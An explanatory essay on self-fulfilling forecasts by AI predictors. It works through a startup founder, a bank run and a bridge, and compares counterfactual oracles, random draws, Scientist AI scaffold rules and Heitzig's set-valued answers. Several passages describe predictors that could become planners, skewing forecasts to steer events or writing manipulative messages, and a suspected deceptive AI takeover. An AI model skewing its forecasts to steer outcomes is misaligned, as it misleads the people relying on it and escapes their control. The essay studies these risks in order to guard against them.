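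If questions about harm made up only a millionth of training, getting them wrong would raise the overall loss by less than a millionth of a nat, and nobody would notice. A predictor could then become superhuman at everything else and remain badly wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give these questions substantial weight.

The danger from shareholders who sell on a bad forecast grows as they trust the predictor more, however it was trained. More accurate probabilities don't remove this danger, because the selling makes the bad forecast accurate too.

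### What would favour either side

Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to test whether *R* is small. Engineers train many predictors from different random starting weights, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would prove much less. If engineers tested 300 predictors from one group and found none dangerous, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 100 in that group are dangerous. Showing that the share is below one in a million would take about three million predictors. To test *C*, engineers could check whether the dangerous predictors in a group differ from the others in any way that training responds to.

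One could test Langosco's argument by training predictors of increasing size only on old records, then connecting them to simulated investors and asking about startups like the founder's. If the larger predictors moved from honest forecasts towards 0.021 or 0.975, giving up accuracy to make the outcome more predictable, planning would be appearing without any reward for it. If predictors of every size gave 0.40 or one of the honest answers, the commenter's view would look better.

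The commenter's claim that training removes planners is also testable. Engineers could teach a small predictor to skew its forecasts to influence events, then resume ordinary training on past data. The commenter's claim would gain support if the behavior disappeared everywhere. If it disappeared on questions about the past but survived on questions about next year, training would have removed it only where it reduced accuracy in training.

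## Decide who chooses among the forecasts

Even if training produced an oracle with no stake in the founder's company, her question would still have three correct answers. If the operator doesn't choose which one her investors read, the choice will depend on accidents of training. Withholding the answer is also a choice, because it leaves her with a 0.4 chance when a forecast of 0.9 would have come true.

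### Drawing the forecast at random

An operator could list the self-consistent forecasts and pick one at random. A fair draw favours no outcome, and a predictor that doesn't control the draw can't use it to steer the outcome. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also allows randomness in a reflective oracle, which answers whether a probability is above a given threshold. The oracle may answer at random only when the two are exactly equal, so randomness never overrides the evidence.

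Choosing between forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent by coin toss gives the founder a 50 per cent chance of success on average, which is better than the 40 per cent she has without a forecast. But suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and its self-consistent forecasts include 10 and 90 per cent. A coin toss between those two raises its chance of failing to 50 per cent. Depositors, shareholders and the government would all have preferred the 10 per cent forecast, but choosing by coin toss gives no weight to that preference.

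Someone also has to decide which forecasts go on the list. If it includes 0.8, the founder's average chance rises to 60 per cent. If it includes every forecast that would come true to within half a percentage point, the draw gives her a hopeful forecast nearly nine times in ten, because the range of such forecasts around 0.8 and 0.9 is about seven times as wide as the range around 0.1. The operator must also draw only once per question and keep a record, or a user can keep asking until the draw gives the forecast they want.

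### Building in a preference

The operator could instead train the predictor to prefer some outcomes, such as banks surviving. Hubinger and colleagues dismiss this possibility in a footnote. They argue that if people could specify the outcomes they wanted, they could reward predictions that bring those outcomes about, but they would then be building an agent and might as well not use a predictor.

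The objection is partly about honesty, since a predictor rewarded for the founder's success would overstate her chances. Restricting the predictor to self-consistent forecasts doesn't fully solve this, because it also estimates which forecasts are self-consistent. If it wrongly reports that a forecast of 0.1 would not come true, a forecast of 0.9 is more likely to be chosen. The preference for success must also suit every question the predictor will receive, including one from a founder whose product is dangerous.

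### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

A question about what would happen if nobody read the forecast has only one correct answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a "counterfactual oracle" around this idea. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. The oracle gets no score when people read its answer. It therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and it gains nothing from influencing its readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram of causes, in which no path leads to the oracle's reward from the world where people read the answer.

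Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies. When the system hid the forecast, a company made a fixed profit. When it published the forecast, the profit was 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. Its self-consistent forecast was 10.5, but the design gave the oracle no incentive to produce it. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

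Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world. The founder asked because she intended to read the answer, so "assuming nobody reads this" was false. Like a consequence-blind predictor, a counterfactual oracle would give her 0.40, which becomes wrong once her investors read it. Labeling the forecast clearly helps only a little, because investors who know that 0.40 describes a world without the forecast still have to guess how other investors will respond to it.

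For warnings, however, the right question is what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Suppose a bridge has a 0.3 chance of collapsing, and its owners will repair it if the forecast is 0.05 or higher, which cuts the chance to 0.01. No forecast is self-consistent, since any forecast below 0.05 leaves the chance at 0.3 and any other lowers it to 0.01. The counterfactual forecast of 0.3 is useful because it leads the owners to repair the bridge, after which the chance is no longer 0.3.

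The design has practical drawbacks. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. The automatic process must be able to check the result, so a question about whether a treatment works requires somebody to try the treatment even though the forecast stays hidden. The operator must also not ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle could predict this and would then forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

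With a language model, an operator would normally use the prompt to describe a world where nobody reads the forecast, instead of training on hidden forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues warn that such a world is suspicious, because people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor. The model might conclude that a deceptive AI has already taken over.

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the model assigns a one in a million chance to people ignoring the predictor for ordinary reasons. It also assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance to a hostile AI being in control, and a 50 per cent chance that people would ignore the predictor in that case. If the model is told only that people ignore the predictor, it should put the probability that a hostile AI is in control at 83 per cent. Its forecast would then largely describe what that AI would do.

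Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring the predictor whenever a random number generator produces a certain result. If that happens one time in a hundred, a world where nobody reads the forecast is no longer strange. If a hostile AI would fake that result half the time, the model's probability of a hostile AI rises to only 0.05 per cent, which is still fifty times its starting figure.

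Even with a random number, other predictors may forecast the answer this one would have given, as if people will read it, so that answer can still affect the predicted world. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the operator probably has to ask about a world with no powerful AI. The answer would then describe a world even further from the founder's situation.

### Writing the rule down outside the predictor

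In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use a different counterfactual, asking how likely the event would be if the predictor answered 0.1, then 0.2, and so on. Heitzig's objection doesn't apply, since the premise is true of whichever figure the operator announces. *The Scientist AI* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make sure the predictor answers such questions accurately. The answers also only trace the reaction curve, so something else must choose a point on it.

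In the Scientist AI design, the scaffold chooses among the forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires it to follow explicit criteria that auditors can inspect. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the scaffold may prefer the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If none is self-consistent, it may release the forecast closest to the probability that results from releasing it. For the bridge, that forecast is a 0.05 chance of collapse. Releasing it leads to repairs and an actual chance of 0.01, a gap of four percentage points.

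The acceptable criteria also include the predictor's fit to its fixed data, its calibration and the size of the gap. These give no reason to prefer 0.1 or 0.9 for the founder, because both figures have no gap, both are calibrated once announced, and the old data don't favour either. Of the listed criteria, only predicted harm suits her case. Like the built-in preference, it ranks outcomes, but people can read, dispute and change this rule, and training never rewards the predictor for satisfying it.

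People must also define the harm, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a very difficult decision about values. They say that a definition able to withstand determined optimization would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human interests. Harm is fairly easy to define for a bank run, but the founder's failure isn't obviously a harm, since a rival's employees may depend on it.

Small errors in the predictor's estimates can also decide which forecast is chosen. If it puts the chance of harm at 1.00 per cent for one forecast and 1.01 per cent for the other, the choice will depend on a difference that is probably noise. A sensible rule would require the difference to exceed the predictor's typical error, and would specify what to do when it doesn't.

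Fornasiere and colleagues mention a tie-break that ignores consequences, choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. One precise version is to choose the most uncertain forecast. The founder would then get 0.8, the unstable answer, and do well. But this rule can also lead to bad outcomes. A bank whose self-consistent forecasts were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 would get 0.4, and would be four times as likely to fail as after the calm forecast of 0.1.

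### Heitzig's condition on a set

Heitzig proposes that the oracle announce a set of probabilities so that it never has to pick one. The difficulty is defining when a set is correct.

The chance of success after announcing the set should lie somewhere in the set, but this condition is too weak. The full range from 0 to 1 always meets it. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} also meet it, and neither contains a smaller set that does, so the oracle would still have to choose between them.

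Heitzig's condition takes account of what readers do with a set. Someone who hears "0.1 to 0.9" may decide that the upper half is more believable and act on that. The oracle's answer permits this narrower reading, so it should remain correct under it. Let *f*(*C*) be the chance of success if people adopt the set *C*. The condition is

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* },

which means that the set contains exactly the chances that could result from some reading of it. Every reading must lead to a chance inside the set, so no reader can prove the answer wrong. Every number in the set must also result from some reading, so the oracle doesn't include possibilities that could never happen.

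One permitted reading is the empty set, which amounts to ignoring the answer. The founder's chance is then 0.4, so every correct set must include 0.4. The single-forecast answers {0.1} and {0.9} are therefore incorrect.

A set of forecasts can help when no single forecast would come true, as with the bridge. Suppose the owners repair the bridge if any figure in the answer is at least 0.05. The set {0.01, 0.3} then meets the condition. Owners who disregard the set or believe only 0.01 leave the bridge alone, so the chance of collapse is 0.3. Owners who believe 0.3 or take both figures seriously repair it, so the chance is 0.01.

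### Why there is a smallest set

Many sets may meet the condition, so the oracle needs a rule for choosing one. Heitzig has it announce the smallest, the one contained in all the others, and uses the Knaster-Tarski theorem to prove that this set exists.

A set is safe if every reading of it leads to a chance inside it. The full range from 0 to 1 is safe, so at least one safe set exists. *S* is the set of numbers that belong to every safe set.

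1. Any reading of *S* is also a reading of every safe set, so the resulting chance lies in all of them and therefore in *S*. So *S* is safe.
2. Suppose *S* contained a number that no reading of *S* produces. Without that number, *S* would still be safe, and it would be smaller. But *S* lies inside every safe set, so this is impossible.
3. So *S* meets both halves of the condition. Any other set that meets the condition is safe, and so contains *S*.

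The argument allows for jumps in how people respond, whereas the 1954 proof for single forecasts needed a continuous curve. If people ignore the forecast, every reading produces the same chance, so the smallest set contains only that number, which is 0.99 for the comet.

### Computing the founder's set

To calculate a set for the founder, Heitzig has to assume how people respond to a range. The assumptions in this example are invented, like the startup curve. People act as if they had heard the midpoint, but the uncertainty unsettles them and pulls her chance back towards 0.4. The pull is stronger for wider ranges, and a range from 0 to 1 would move her chance 60 per cent of the way to 0.4.

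The computation starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds the result of every possible reading.

| Round | Readings that give new results | Set after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no answer | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40, 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.31; both 0.31 and 0.40 | 0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 |

The fourth round lowers the lowest number to 0.17. Later rounds approach 0.1 without reaching it, so Heitzig also includes any number that the members approach. If people's response varies continuously with the set, nothing more is needed.

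On a fine grid of probabilities, the smallest set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus separate points up to 0.40. It contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9. Any reading that uses only numbers between 0.1 and 0.4 leads to a chance in the same range, so the computation never leaves it. The gaps between the upper points are real, since a finer grid produces more of them.

A newspaper would struggle to report such a set, and Heitzig also considers allowing only intervals. Suppose that a higher forecast never lowers the chance, and that the chance after a range is announced always lies between the lowest and highest chances that single figures inside it would produce. The smallest interval then runs from the chance without a forecast to the forecast reached by starting at that chance and revising repeatedly. For the founder, it would be 0.10 to 0.40.

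An interval that runs to the nearest stable forecast may not contain the founder's actual chance. If she had a 0.6 chance without a forecast, the interval would be 0.6 to 0.9. But investors who settled on 0.6 would give her a 0.54 chance, which is below the interval, and further revision would lead down to 0.1.

Heitzig's other version, the even-handed one, must include every self-consistent single forecast as well as the chance if no forecast is made. The computation then starts from 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 and produces the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig sees a real choice between the two versions, since one says as little as possible and the other treats all self-fulfilling forecasts alike.

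Either set could be hard to compute. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 sets of whole percentages, and the predictor would have to predict how people respond to each one it considers. Allowing only intervals reduces the number to 5,151. Heitzig's list of open problems includes how to estimate responses to reports that nobody has read.

The method fits the Scientist AI design fairly well. The predictor would forecast the response to each possible report and be graded only on accuracy, while a separate search in the scaffold would find the set. Sets could also improve the guardrail that blocks harmful actions. The guardrail would allow an action if the predictor's whole range for the chance of harm is below the limit, and could refer the decision to a person if the limit falls inside the range.

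### What the choice costs people

The table compares the options for the founder, using her curve and Heitzig's assumptions about how people respond to a range.

| What the operator does | What investors read | Chance that the startup succeeds (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the answer | nothing | 40 |
| Asks about a world without readers | 0.40 | 31 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.1 or 0.9 | 50 on average |
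| Chooses the most uncertain forecast | 0.8 | 80 |
| Treats her failure as the harm to avoid | 0.9 | 90 |
| Announces the smallest set | 0.10 to 0.26, and points up to 0.40 | 22 |
| Announces the even-handed set | 0.10 to 0.90 | 41 |

Reporting the smallest set leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but it nearly halves the founder's chance of success compared with saying nothing. The rule would do the same to every founder like her. Heitzig set out to remove the oracle's discretion, not its influence, and the rule does that. But a fixed rule can still favour failure, as retraining did, in both cases because the founder's starting chance is below 0.8.

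The even-handed set barely affects her, and she learns little from it except that her prospects depend on what investors believe, which she probably knew. She could also justifiably feel that the oracle had withheld something useful, since it had identified a forecast that would have given her a 90 per cent chance.

A set of forecasts can be wide even when only one single-number forecast would come true. Suppose the road from the first section jams nine times in ten without a forecast, and drivers respond to a range as they would to some number within it. The smallest interval is then 0.1 to 0.9, although 0.5 is the only self-consistent forecast. The interval accurately covers the outcomes that different readings of it would lead to, but it doesn't help a driver decide whether to set out.

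A wide answer also leaves the choice of forecast to whoever summarizes it. The startup succeeds 83 per cent of the time if investors take the range from 0.8 to 0.9 as the believable part of the even-handed set, but only 10 per cent of the time if they settle on 0.1. Journalists and other chatbots would often narrow the answer, the founder would do so in her own presentations, and nobody would audit their choices.

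Letting the person who asks choose the forecast is attractive when the question affects only them, such as whether they will go running, but it works badly when others have a stake. Suppose two startups compete for the same customers and only one can do well. The self-consistent forecasts are then 0.9 for one company and 0.1 for the other, or the reverse. Each founder wants a different pair, and whoever chooses also chooses for her rival. The same problem arises in an election with two self-fulfilling forecasts, with millions of people on each side.

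Whoever decides which forecasts are available has power even if somebody else chooses among them. The set rule depends on the estimated chance without a forecast. For the startup, the smallest interval is 0.10 to 0.79 if that estimate is 0.79, but 0.81 to 0.90 if it is 0.81. An analyst who raised the estimate by two percentage points could turn a discouraging report into an encouraging one, and the rule would still look neutral to an auditor.

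Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth" oracle, can only pick from a list of answers that people have checked in advance, which prevents it from writing a manipulative message. They warn that a safe list can still be used for an unsafe question. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it. The founder's question is one of these if the list contains only "success" and "failure", and investors treat either answer as certain. Without an answer, the chance of failure is 60 per cent, but either answer would come true 95 per cent of the time if given. Combining answers adds another danger. Using a list of 32 messages twice gives 1,024 combinations, and checking each message separately doesn't check the combinations.

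### A procedure for choosing

No option is best for every question, but an operator can decide case by case in roughly this order.

1. Check whether there is a choice at all. Ask the predictor what would happen after each possible forecast, and include silence as one of the possibilities. If only one forecast would come true, and no distant one would nearly come true, announce it. In the discussion under *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a participant suggests that this case is probably also the safer one.
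2. If people want the answer in order to prevent something, as with the bridge, ask what would happen if nobody read it. Publish the figure as a warning, and say that it assumes nobody acts.
3. If the people affected broadly agree on which outcome is worse, as they do about a bank run, write down that outcome as the harm and let the scaffold choose the self-consistent forecast that makes it least likely. Require the predicted difference to be larger than the predictor's usual error.
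4. If they disagree, don't let the predictor, the operator or the person asking choose alone. Where the decision belongs to some public body, such as an election authority, ask it for a rule before anyone sees the candidate forecasts. Otherwise consider the even-handed set, and publish next to it what each figure would lead to.
5. Before releasing a set, estimate its effect and compare it with silence. If the set moves the outcome a long way, as the smallest set does for the founder, withhold it unless those affected would accept that effect.
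6. Use a coin only when the stakes are small and the outcomes don't add up across questions. Draw once, and keep the result even if the user asks again.
7. Record the candidates, the estimated chance without a forecast, the rule and the forecast released. Have someone outside the company check whether the released forecasts lean towards one kind of outcome, because a rule that looks neutral on one question may favour the same people on a thousand.
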